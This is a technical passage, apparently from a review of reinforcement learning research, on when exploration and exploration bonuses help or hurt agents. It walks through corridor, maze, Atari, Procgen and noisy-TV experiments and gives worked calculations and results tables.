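Optimism was also not enough by itself. When Bayrooti and colleagues added it to a model that treated errors in position and reward as unrelated, the agent learned less efficiently in the larger maze. In a task where a robot had to visit valuable areas of a map, HOT-GP did only marginally better than DDPG, which explores by randomly varying its actions. The robot could observe the centres of the valuable areas, so it probably had less to gain from searching.

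### Rewards the agent must pay to see

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor where optimism fails because the agent can try an option without learning its value. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the agent's starting position, and a large coin lies at the far right. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects, but sees the amount only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it during training to find out which coin is larger.

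Suppose the agent thinks either coin could be worth up to 1, γ is 0.99, and the left coin is one step away while the right coin is ten steps away. The optimistic value of the left coin is 0.99 and that of the right coin is 0.90. Pressing the button first would lower either value by, say, 0.2, so the agent goes left without pressing. Because it sees no reward, it gets no evidence against its belief that the left coin might be worth 1, and it collects the same small coin in every later episode.

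More optimism about the coins would not get the agent to press the button, because it would raise the value of collecting them without the button by at least as much. Thompson sampling would not either, because whatever coin values the agent draws, the best plan for those values does not include pressing the button. The button is worth pressing only for what the agent would learn, and neither method assigns any value to that information.

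Parisi and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent visit everything, whether or not it expects a reward:

1. Find the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often.
2. If ln t/N is above 0.01, head for that combination. Here t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried it.
3. Otherwise, take the best-known action.

The state includes whether the button is on, so collecting a coin with the button on and collecting it with the button off are different combinations, and the agent has to try both. The agent learns a separate value function for each combination, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. It can always see whether it has arrived, so it can learn the routes even while the coins' values are hidden.

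This exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. If the agent needs at most D steps on average to reach any combination, the expected number of exploring steps up to time t is less than

SAD × (ln t/0.01 + 1)

This grows only with the logarithm of t, but the agent tries every combination infinitely often. The proof does not cover environments with traps.

Parisi and colleagues tested the rule in eight small environments, first with all rewards visible and then with rewards hidden in five different ways. In some versions the agent could take a penalty of 0.2 to see a reward, and in others it had to press a button or complete a sequence of actions. Only their rule found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across the environments and versions, with 100 runs of each. The other methods included epsilon-greedy, count-based bonuses and simple optimism. When all rewards were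 visible and nothing was random, simple optimism was already very efficient, so the new rule added little. In River Swim, a very noisy environment, the rule was not significantly better than the other methods even with hidden rewards.

The scoring favoured heavy exploration because Parisi and colleagues measured how well the agent would do if it stopped exploring, which left out penalties for pressing the button during training. The agent never met the rule's condition for stopping. In one run of 40,000 steps, it tried the least-visited combination 374 times, but the rule required about 1,060. If the agent were scored by regret, which includes losses during training, its lead would be smaller and might disappear.

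Different starting values are a less likely explanation for the new agent's lead. It started with pessimistic estimates and most of the other agents started with optimistic ones, but the other agents did worse when they also started with pessimistic estimates.

Visiting everything is also wasteful when some actions can't reveal a reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) replaced that rule with an algorithm that learns a model and makes sure it observes every reward it can. It learned faster than earlier methods in more than four dozen benchmarks, and the improvement was greater when the agent knew in advance how to make rewards visible. If some rewards can never be seen, the algorithm chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

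### Levels the agent has not seen

Checking unfamiliar parts of an environment can also help when it does nothing for the current task. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows this with a 5 × 5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach a goal in an adjacent corner, four steps away. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the same goal, eight steps away.

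The epsilon-greedy and UCB agents both learned the training task quickly. In the test, the UCB agent reliably took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy agent did worse and its results varied widely from run to run. Once an epsilon-greedy agent has settled on the direct route, it rarely sees the far side of the grid. With ε = 0.1, it would make the four wrong moves in a row that lead straight from its usual start to the test start about once in 2.5 million episodes. The UCB agent keeps returning to actions it has neglected, so it also learns what to do on the far side.

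Tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings for each agent, ran each setting 100 times, and chose the one with the best test results. But the experiment does not show that the agent needs to track its uncertainty. Starting the training episodes in random places would presumably have worked too, because it would also have given the agent experience of the whole grid.

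The grid is an easy case of generalisation, because the agent could have visited the test start during training. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the test levels are new. Jiang and colleagues built an agent called EDE for this setting. It has several prediction heads, each of which predicts quantiles of the possible returns for every action. EDE treats disagreement between the heads about the same quantile as epistemic uncertainty, and the spread between quantiles as aleatoric uncertainty. It picks the action with the highest average predicted return plus a multiple of its epistemic uncertainty.

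Separating epistemic uncertainty from the rest matters because similar-looking situations can have different values in different levels, and the agent does not know which level it is in. More visits will not remove that variation. On Procgen, adding a bonus for total uncertainty made DQN worse, whereas a bonus for epistemic uncertainty alone improved QR-DQN, the algorithm EDE is based on.

EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times QR-DQN's, over five runs of each game. Some of this gain came from more varied data rather than directly from the uncertainty bonus, because EDE collects experience with several copies of the agent that explore to different degrees. Its score fell without this variation, though it fell further without the uncertainty bonus. QR-DQN was also a weak baseline, and IDAAC, which does not use this kind of exploration, had an average score similar to EDE's.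 Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on only one of the 16 games, so tuning to each game does not explain the result.

Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for Rainbow, which differed only in how it explored. The agents are more closely matched here, but the result is weaker evidence about generalisation. Because the supply of training worlds is practically endless, Jiang and colleagues count Crafter as a test of learning efficiently across many worlds.

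*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) offers an explanation for why visiting more of the training levels should help in a level the agent could never have visited. If an agent trains only on the states along its best routes, an irrelevant feature such as the background colour may happen to correlate with the correct action. The agent can learn to rely on the colour, then fail when it changes. In the paper's example, the correlation disappears when the agent trains on all reachable states.

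*Explore-Go* (2024) applies this idea by starting training episodes with a phase of pure exploration. In its simpler environments, random actions were enough for this phase. For Procgen, the researchers judged that random actions would not reach enough different states, so they trained a separate agent with an RND bonus to explore for up to 200 steps. They suspected that this agent did not explore very well either, and several earlier studies had found that exploration methods designed for a single environment can do poorly when the levels keep changing.

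### Rewards that arrive after the exploring is done

In *reward-free exploration*, the agent explores before it has any task. Parisi and colleagues describe a 2020 algorithm by Jin and colleagues in which the agent first collects data, then stops interacting with the environment and uses the data to learn a policy for each reward function it receives. Coverage matters here because of how a value depends on the reward:

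Q(s, a) = the sum of M(s, a, s′, a′) × r(s′, a′) over all s′ and a′

M is how often the policy will reach state s′ and take action a′ there, with later visits counting for less. An agent that already knows its reward can ignore errors in M wherever r is zero, but one that doesn't has to get M right everywhere, because a later task might put all the reward in a place it skipped.

Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty helps an agent collect this data. Their agent learns a family of policies, each suited to a different possible reward, and uses an ensemble to estimate how uncertain it is about each policy's value. Every 100 steps, it picks the policy with the most uncertain value and follows it. The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, on 15 tasks in simulated environments,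 including walking robots and a maze.

Over ten runs, an agent that had explored by random actions did poorly in every environment. A better control, which picked policies at random from the same family, often reached final scores similar to the uncertainty-driven agent's but needed more data. The difference was smaller on the easier tasks, in which a two-legged "cheetah" learns to move. Much of the advantage over random actions therefore came from following a coherent policy for many steps, and using uncertainty to choose the policy added a further gain.

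The exact measure of uncertainty seems to have mattered less. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tried guiding an agent by uncertainty about M instead of uncertainty about value. In the maze, the two measures were weakly related, with one explaining about 18 percent of the variation in the other. The two agents explored differently but performed about equally well.

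## Where checking costs performance

An agent loses reward by checking whenever it spends steps on options that turn out not to matter. The optimistic agent in the corridor with ten unopened doors gave up 28 units of reward this way. An agent that explores using a bonus also spends part of its learning on how to collect that bonus for as long as it stays above zero, which can make its policy worse at the task. The bonus also shrinks with every visit, so the agent is trying to maximise a reward that keeps changing.

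### When opening ten doors pays for itself

Suppose there is an even chance that one of the ten unfamiliar doors gives 0.9 instead of 0.2. An agent that finds this door earns 0.3 more at every later step than it would from the 0.6 door, so checking gains an average of 0.15 a step. The agent needs 28/0.15, or about 190, further steps to make up the 28 units. Counting the 70 steps of checking, it breaks even after nearly 260 steps.

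The true figure is lower, because this estimate includes the full 28-unit loss even if the 0.9 door exists. If it does, its score never falls below 0.9, while a bad door's score drops to 0.91 after two tries. The agent therefore opens each of the nine bad doors twice and doesn't try any of them a third time for about 20,000 steps. It gives up about 7 units on them and starts collecting the extra 0.3 in the first round. With these corrections, it breaks even after a total of about 135 steps.

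That comparison is with an agent that never opens an unfamiliar door. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would find the 0.9 door after 110 steps on average, so checking has a smaller advantage over it, and the break-even point moves back up to about 175 steps.

The payments in this example also never vary. An agent that knew this would open each door once, lose at most 4 units, and recover them in under 30 steps. Noisy payments would probably increase the loss, because the agent might give up on a good door whose first payments were low.

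The result depends most on how likely the 0.9 door is and how much the agent values future reward. If the chance were one in ten instead of one in two, the agent would need about 880 steps to earn more than one that never checks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 70 steps away is worth half as much as one now, and even at an even chance the agent never fully recovers the reward it loses by checking, however long it stays. An agent satisfied with 0.6 has no reason to check.

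### A biased policy and a moving target

The agent in the corridor keeps its bonus separate from its averages, so someone who stopped it after 30 steps could ignore the bonus and read off the best door it had found. Agents built on neural networks usually add the bonus to the reward before they learn from it, so their learned values include both. Suppose one route is worse than another by 0.05 and the bonus for a route is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken it. An agent that already knows the better route well has to take the worse one about 400 times before the bonus no longer makes up the difference. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a persistent bonus can keep an agent exploring actions it already understands.

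*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) isolated this bias in a 40 × 40 grid with one goal. Each agent started with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so it did not need to search for the goal. A version of DQN quickly learned the best route without a bonus, but kept exploring when it was given a count-based bonus.

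The bonus can also change faster than the agent learns. The agent then goes to the state it judges most novel and stays there for the rest of the episode, although the state soon stops being novel. It may explore only one new state per episode when it could have passed through several. Storing experience makes this worse because most of these agents learn from a memory of past steps, and each step keeps the bonus that applied when the agent took it. The agent therefore goes on learning that a place is novel long after it has become familiar.

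Their remedy, DEEP, trains two policies on the same stored experience. The *task policy* learns only from the task's reward, and the *exploration policy* learns only from the bonus. While collecting data, the agent chooses actions with probability

P(a) ∝ π_task(a) × π_explore(a)

so it favours actions that are both promising and informative. With continuous actions, it draws 64 candidates from the task policy and picks among them according to the exploration policy. DEEP recalculates each bonus when it learns from a step, which keeps old bonuses out of the exploration policy, and it updates that policy faster than would be safe for the task policy. When the researchers test the agent, they use the task policy alone.

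Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with plain SAC and with SAC plus a bonus on four simulated control tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup and making a two-legged figure walk. The bonus made SAC much worse on two tasks and no better on the other two. DEEP matched or slightly outperformed plain SAC on all four. Training one policy on the sum of separate value estimates for the task and the bonus did not help, so DEEP's benefit seems to come from its separate task policy.

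These four tasks favour random exploration. The benchmark's designers adjusted each task until at least one existing agent could solve it. In many tasks, the agent also starts each episode in a random position, often close to success. Whitney and colleagues made harder versions with a narrower range of starting positions and less frequent rewards. The walker, for instance, started on the floor. On these versions, the bonus helped SAC in two tasks and hurt it in two, and DEEP learned much faster than SAC.

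DEEP removes the bias, but the agent still spends steps exploring. Testing only the task policy leaves those steps out of the score, though they would matter for a robot that has to do useful work while it learns. Whitney and colleagues also built a hallway with a very small goal close to the starting point. SAC found the goal sooner through random movements, while DEEP was exploring the rest of the hallway.

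### Exploration bonuses on Atari games

The best-known evidence that bonuses can lower performance comes from Atari games. By 2019, several research groups had used bonuses to get high scores on Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN had struggled. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) pointed out that these agents also differed in their learning algorithms and training time. For a fair comparison, they added each bonus to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained it for 200 million frames.

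The four bonuses were two count-based bonuses, RND, and ICM, which rewards the agent when it fails to predict the consequences of its actions. All four reward novelty or surprise rather than epistemic uncertainty itself. The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then ran it unchanged on other games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did badly, while agents with the best exploration bonuses scored about 5,000 points. The bonuses were about level with epsilon-greedy on five of the six other games classed as hard to explore, but on Gravitar, the sixth, epsilon-greedy beat them by a wide margin. Taïga and colleagues concluded that bonuses typically hurt performance on easier games, though the harm varied by bonus. In a set of five mostly easy games, a count-based bonus did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game except Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched epsilon-greedy but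 never beat it.

This result is partly explained by how games came to be labeled "hard to explore". Researchers had given that label to games in which an early DQN agent with epsilon-greedy exploration failed to score well. Rainbow explores just as randomly but learns more from what it finds, and it did not fail on these games. A game labeled this way does not necessarily have a long effective horizon.

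### Repeating a random action

Random exploration can also improve without any record of what is unfamiliar. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, argued that the main weakness of epsilon-greedy is that it never keeps going in one direction. Their version works as follows:

1. With probability 1 − ε, take the best-known action for one step.
2. Otherwise, pick an action at random and a duration n, with the probability of each duration proportional to 1/n².
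3. Repeat the action for n steps, then return to step 1.

About 61 percent of these explorations last a single step, 6 percent last at least ten, and 0.6 percent last at least 100. With four actions and an ε of 0.1, the agent has about a 1 in 600 chance, each time it chooses, of starting a run of ten or more steps in a particular direction. Ordinary epsilon-greedy takes ten exploratory steps in a row in that direction about once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

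Dabney and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games with Rainbow and with R2D2, a stronger agent of the same family. They trained R2D2 for 30 billion frames. In the table, a score of 1 equals human performance, and the human gap is how far the agent falls short of humans on average.

| Agent | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with an RND bonus | 11.14 | 0.151 |
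| R2D2 with a bootstrapped ensemble | 16.62 | 0.096 |
| R2D2 with repeated random actions | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow with epsilon-greedy | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with a count-based bonus | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow with repeated random actions | 2.30 | 0.130 |

Both bonuses lowered the median score by roughly a quarter to a third. They still often did better than repeating actions on the hard exploration games, and RND had the highest mean score of the four R2D2 agents because it did extremely well on some games.

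The bootstrapped ensemble directs exploration without adding anything to the reward, and it didn't lower the median score or the agent's standing against humans. Taïga and colleagues found that NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights and also learns from the true reward, consistently matched epsilon-greedy on the easy games. Much of the loss on Atari therefore seems to come from changing the reward rather than from directing exploration, although these two methods may also just explore less than the bonuses do.

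Repeating an action helps only if the action does roughly the same thing everywhere. Repetition works on a version of DeepSea in which one action always moves the agent right, but Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy on the version where each action's effect varies from cell to cell. An agent that repeats actions can also waste thousands of steps walking into a wall, or keep walking into a trap that ends the episode.

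### Changing only the reward

Atari games differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a bonus helps in one and hurts in another. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) kept the environment, agents and training settings fixed and changed only the reward.

Their main environment, MysteryPath, is a grid with an invisible path from the start to a goal. The agent can see its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. Each episode lasts at most 128 steps and has a new path, which stays the same throughout. To succeed, the agent has to try steps, remember which ones were safe, and retrace them after each fall, so checking is necessary but only helps an agent that can remember what it found.

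The agents learned with PPO and differed only in the kind of memory network they used. The bonus that matters most is E3B, which rewards observations unlike those the agent has already had in the same episode:

bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the current observation, and C is a matrix that summarizes the descriptions from earlier in the episode. If every tile had a completely distinct description, the bonus would be 1/(n + c), where n is how many times the agent has already visited the tile in that episode and c is a small constant. E3B therefore works much like a visit count that resets each episode. A second bonus, NovelD, rewards the agent only when it enters a place for the first time in an episode and that place is more novel than the one it came from.

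The researchers used four rewards, each of which includes 1 for reaching the goal:

- *Sparse* adds nothing else.
- *Aligned* adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
- *Distractor* adds about 0.0008 each time the agent re-enters a tile it already knows.
- *Penalty* subtracts about 0.008 for each step off the path.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over ten runs, for one network that gained a lot from the bonus (RetNet) and one that gained little (GRU).

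| Reward | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | RetNet, NovelD | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Aligned | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Distractor | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The E3B bonus more than tripled RetNet's success rate with the sparse reward, but at the same strength it lowered the rate from 0.75 to 0.61 with the aligned reward. With the aligned reward, it also lowered the success rate of three of the other four memory networks and left the fourth about the same.

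The aligned reward already encourages the agent to try new steps and trains the network on which ones to remember. A bonus for visiting new tiles adds nothing and can steer the agent away from what the aligned reward encourages. With E3B, success rates are nearly the same under all four rewards, so the bonus seems to have largely cancelled the benefit of the aligned reward.

The size of the bonus makes this plausible. With the sparse reward, E3B added about 0.02 per step on average, or about 2.6 over a full episode of 128 steps, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that reaches the goal early also gives up the bonus from the remaining steps. NovelD added about a tenth as much per step and did little harm with the aligned reward. It even raised the success rate of one network, GatedDeltaNet, from 0.67 to 0.82.

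With the sparse reward, an agent with no memory reached the goal in about 6 percent of episodes without a bonus and in 0.2 percent with the E3B exploration bonus. The bonus made the agent explore more of the grid, but without memory it could not use what it found.

#### Frequent rewards that do not help

The distractor reward tests whether the aligned reward made the bonus unnecessary simply by being frequent. Malegaonkar and colleagues made the two rewards equally frequent, but the agent gets the distractor for revisiting familiar tiles, which doesn't help it learn where the path leads. Revisiting tiles isn't worth doing for its own sake either, since doing it forever would earn at most 0.16 in discounted reward, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

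Without a bonus, however, every memory network did worse with the distractor reward than with the sparse one. The agents settled for the small, easy reward. E3B brought RetNet back to 0.55, almost exactly its level with the sparse reward. Two equally frequent rewards therefore had opposite effects on the value of checking. The trail of breadcrumbs to the wrong corner had a similar effect.

Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the difference using *reward machines*, simple devices that compute the reward from the events of an episode and store only what they need to do so. For the sparse reward, the machine stores nothing, because the reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the visible goal. The agent needs to remember the path, but the reward doesn't directly train its network to do so. The researchers call such a reward *structurally sparse*. For the aligned reward, the machine has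 to track the path to detect progress, so learning to predict the reward also means learning to remember the path. The distractor reward is frequent but still structurally sparse.

By this account, checking helps less when the reward already trains the agent in what it needs to know, and a strong bonus can then hurt performance. But a designer can offer an aligned reward in MysteryPath only because they know where the hidden path is. In tasks where nobody knows the route in advance, this alternative to checking may not exist.

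#### A small penalty that stops exploration

With the penalty reward and no bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on tiles they knew were safe until time ran out. In the final 80 percent of training they typically had no falls, and they never reached the goal in 20 million steps. They still acted at random, but only where it was safe.

Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. This slightly overstates the case, since an agent that doesn't know the path will usually fall a few times while finding it. The falls are still well worth it. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet fell about seven times per episode, which reduced its reward by about 0.05, and it reached the goal in roughly 60 percent of episodes. The agents without a bonus avoided that small loss but missed all of those successes.

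Either bonus ended the deadlock. In the runs for which the researchers report a first success, agents with a bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The researchers argue that the bonus did not simply outweigh the penalty, because NovelD's average bonus per step was 0.3 times the penalty for a step off the path. This comparison is not fully convincing, because NovelD gives its bonus only on first visits. If fewer than about three in ten steps were first visits, the average bonus on those steps was larger than the penalty.

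In this variant, caution lowers performance because the agent checks too little. A similar penalty for moving did not cause this collapse in MemoryS13, the study's second environment, so the effect depends on the layout as well as the penalty.

#### Tasks with less to discover

In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor, and turn towards the matching object at the end. Guessing succeeds half the time. Without a bonus, three of the five memory networks did no better than guessing, but with the E3B bonus they succeeded in 91 to 98 percent of episodes. The bonus encouraged the agents to look for the object, and they then had only one fact to remember.

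In the third environment, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and must repeat them in reverse order. Its actions don't affect which symbols it sees, so it cannot explore. Neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 0.08. Uninformative checking was harmless here because there was nothing to divert the agent towards.

The researchers also prove that a bonus has nothing to correct when two conditions hold. Working out the reward must require all the memory the task does, and no adjustment to the immediate rewards can lead to better choices. An agent that always takes the action with the best immediate reward is then already optimal. The theorem describes ideal planning, not how a neural network learns. The study covers only one learning algorithm, three small environments and bonuses that reset with each episode.

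### Whether better tuning removes the losses

Retuning the bonuses raised scores on the games used for tuning, but not on other easy games. Taïga and colleagues had first tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, which probably made the agents explore too much in easier games. In a later version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) retuned RND and one of the count-based bonuses on five other games, including Pong and Breakout, and ran them on all 60 Atari games. Across the whole set, the two bonuses still helped little except in a few games. Extending the runs on the hard games from 200 million frames to a billion showed no benefit either.

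Whitney and colleagues tried four bonus sizes between 0.01 and 10 and reported that the best one impaired SAC on two of the original control tasks. They used the same size for all tasks, however, so choosing a size for each task might have reduced the damage.

The objection applies more strongly to the 2026 study. Malegaonkar and colleagues chose a bonus strength of 0.03 by testing E3B on the sparse reward. There, RetNet's success rate rose from 0.30 at a strength of 0.003 to 0.475 at 0.03. In a shorter test with one run per network, a strength of 0.1 reduced success to zero for both networks they tried. They did not repeat the test with the aligned reward. The results with the much smaller NovelD bonus suggest that a weaker E3B bonus might have done no harm there. The experiment shows that a strength that works well with one reward can be harmful with another, but not that every useful bonus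 would be harmful with the aligned reward.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, make the best case that the tuning is at fault. Across 61 Atari games, a PPO agent with an RND bonus had an estimated 0.49 probability of scoring higher than the same agent without one. They then tried several bonus sizes on a selection of games, and none helped consistently. The best size was also hard to guess. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

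Their solution, EIPO, adjusts the balance during training. It trains one policy on the task's reward alone and another on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

α goes up when the second policy earns less task reward than the first, so the bonus counts for relatively less, and goes down when the second policy earns more. With this adjustment, the probability of beating plain PPO rose from 0.49 to 0.65. EIPO also did better than RND with a bonus size chosen separately for each game, and than a bonus that faded out on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose as training went on, but in some it fell, which means the agent needed more exploration late in training.

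Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small map that has a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appear at new random places in the corridor in each episode, so they always look novel. The RND agent tended to get stuck in the corridor collecting the novelty bonus, a case of attraction to noise, and earned less reward than an agent with no bonus. EIPO earned more than either. However, it can't make a poor bonus informative, and its gains were less consistent in preliminary tests that used ICM instead of RND.

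A more recent method automatically adjusts the weight on epistemic uncertainty. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement within an ensemble to estimate how much the agent would learn from each action. In the simplest version, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated task value, but with probability ε it takes the action with the highest long-term information value instead of a random one. This keeps the information bonus out of the estimate of task value. The main version combines task value and information value in a softmax-like rule and tunes the weight on information. Added to SAC and similar algorithms, it performed best in the paper's tests on a range of simulated control tasks, including some with image inputs.

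These results support part of the objection. Much of the loss is avoidable, but choosing a better fixed size for the bonus is often not enough. The agent needs a way to reduce the bonus when it starts to interfere with the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues kept the size of their bonus fixed throughout training, so an adjustable one might also have prevented the drop from 0.75 to 0.61.

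## When the uncertainty estimate is wrong or irrelevant

An agent can waste time on unfamiliar things even in an environment where checking would help. Its uncertainty estimate may be wrong, causing it to re-examine things it already understands or overlook things it doesn't. Or it may be seeking novelty, surprise or control, all of which can be high where it has nothing left to learn. A better estimator fixes only the first problem, though either can make the agent look too cautious to get on with its task.

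### An alarm and a display

Viteri and colleagues built an environment in which the agent's estimates are exact, so any bad choice must come from what the agent is pursuing. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. It also has a display that can show a digit and a colour. The agent has an "inspect" button and two "play" buttons, and its first press fixes the machine's mode for good:

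- If the agent presses "inspect", the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- If the agent presses either "play" button, the machine shows a random digit and colour, and the agent loses its chance to ask about the alarm. The display then stays on.

After the first press, the agent observes the display and the alarm in turn. While the display is on, the agent's choice of button sets the digit and a fair coin sets the colour. The agent can hear the alarm equally well in both modes. It knows all these rules from the start, so it only has to learn about the alarm. It assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

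Inspecting is the better way to explore because it gives the agent all the information it would have got by skipping the inspection, and more. An agent that inspected could write a realistic record of what it would have seen with the display on, by tossing a coin for each colour and copying in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that skipped the inspection can't write a realistic record of what it would have found, because the alarm may still be due later, however long it has been silent. Any rule the agent uses to guess the missing answer will be wrong at least half the time in at least one possible world.

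Three common exploration rewards nevertheless favour the display. The first is a count-based bonus of 1/√n for making the same observation for the nth time. With the display off, the agent observes the same blank at nearly every step and collects a total bonus of about 200 over 10,000 steps. With the display on, it can spread its observations over several kinds and collect about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this total over 64 steps or more skips the inspection.

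A surprise reward equals −log₂ of the probability the agent had assigned to what it then observed. Each random colour always gives a reward of 1 bit, because experience cannot make a fair coin predictable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives about 3 bits in total if it inspects and more than 52 if it keeps the display on. It prefers to keep the display on for every discount factor below 1.

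Empowerment, the measure of control that kept one agent from ever leaving its starting position, fails for a different reason. The agent can choose the digit, so the working display gives it 1 bit of control each time. It already knows exactly what the buttons do, but it skips the inspection to keep that control.

A reward for visiting as varied a set of states as possible can have the same weakness. In a separate example with three states, every optimal policy under such a reward moves to a random state and stays there, never taking the action that would reveal how the environment works.

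This standard of comparison is strict because it considers the worst possible delay. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that skipped the inspection sees only a 1 in 1,025 chance that the alarm will ever ring, so on average it has lost little except time. But this depends on the agent being able to hear the alarm. If it couldn't, the three rewards would still favour the display, and the agent would never find out whether the alarm rings.

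### Which information rewards choose the inspection

Viteri and colleagues also tested four rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs about which possible world it is in:

- *Information gain* is the expected fall in the entropy of those beliefs.
- The *Brier* reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities.
- The *Absolute* reward adds up the sizes of the changes.
- The *Hellinger* reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

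All four choose the inspection for every discount factor below 1. A random colour earns nothing under any of them, because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the alarm.

A second example separates the four. The world consists of four unknown bits, all equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action reveals all four immediately. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and the agent can then never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

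| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and Absolute rewards favour learning less, because they add up every movement of the agent's beliefs, and learning in stages involves more movement. The expected totals for information gain and the Brier reward depend only on where the beliefs start and end.

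An agent rewarded for information gain may still skip the inspection if it adds up its reward forever without discounting. In the alarm environment, every policy then earns exactly 2 bits, the whole of the initial uncertainty, because even an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain. Discounting breaks the tie by making early answers worth more, but it can also lead an agent to choose less information sooner over more information later. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent would choose three bits now over four bits three steps later.

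For a finite set of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and the Brier reward are both reliable if the agent gives every world a nonzero probability, meaning that a policy that explores strictly better than another always gets a higher total. The proof uses the fact that the error in any one world can't exceed the average error divided by the smallest probability the agent gives to any world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any world.

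An infinite set of worlds has no smallest probability, but the guarantee for information gain still holds if the agent gives every world some probability, its initial uncertainty is finite, and the set is *compact*. Compact roughly means that any series of worlds that grow ever more alike approaches a world in the set. The set of alarm worlds isn't compact, because as the delay gets longer, the worlds approach one that the agent has ruled out, in which the inspection indicates an alarm that never comes.

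These results describe policies that maximise each reward perfectly, whereas a learning agent might find the inspection by chance during training. They also assume that the agent can list the possible worlds and update its beliefs exactly, which is rarely practical. Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration for any set of worlds, but proved that no algorithm can compute it in general.

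### The noisy television

The display is a variation on an older problem, the *noisy television*. A curious agent in a maze finds a television showing static. If the agent is rewarded for errors in its predictions, it keeps watching, because it can never predict the next picture. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is always on from one that the agent can control with a remote, which lets it produce surprises at any time. *CIG* tests agents on several noise sources of this kind, including a robot arm whose appearance changes at random when it presses a certain button.

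An agent in front of a television has a harder job than the agent with the alarm, because it has to learn from data that the static is random. Even an agent that pursues the right quantity can therefore misjudge it for a while.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured how much damage the noise does and included an agent that moved at random. Each of the grid's 900 cells showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half the grid, each cell always showed the same picture, while in the other half the pixels were random on every visit. The agents started on the noisy side of the border and had 35,000 steps to learn to predict the pictures. The table gives the average error on the learnable cells over five runs.

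| What the agent sought | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| RND error, computed from the picture | 6.84 |
| RND error, computed from the position | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated noise level | 1.86 |

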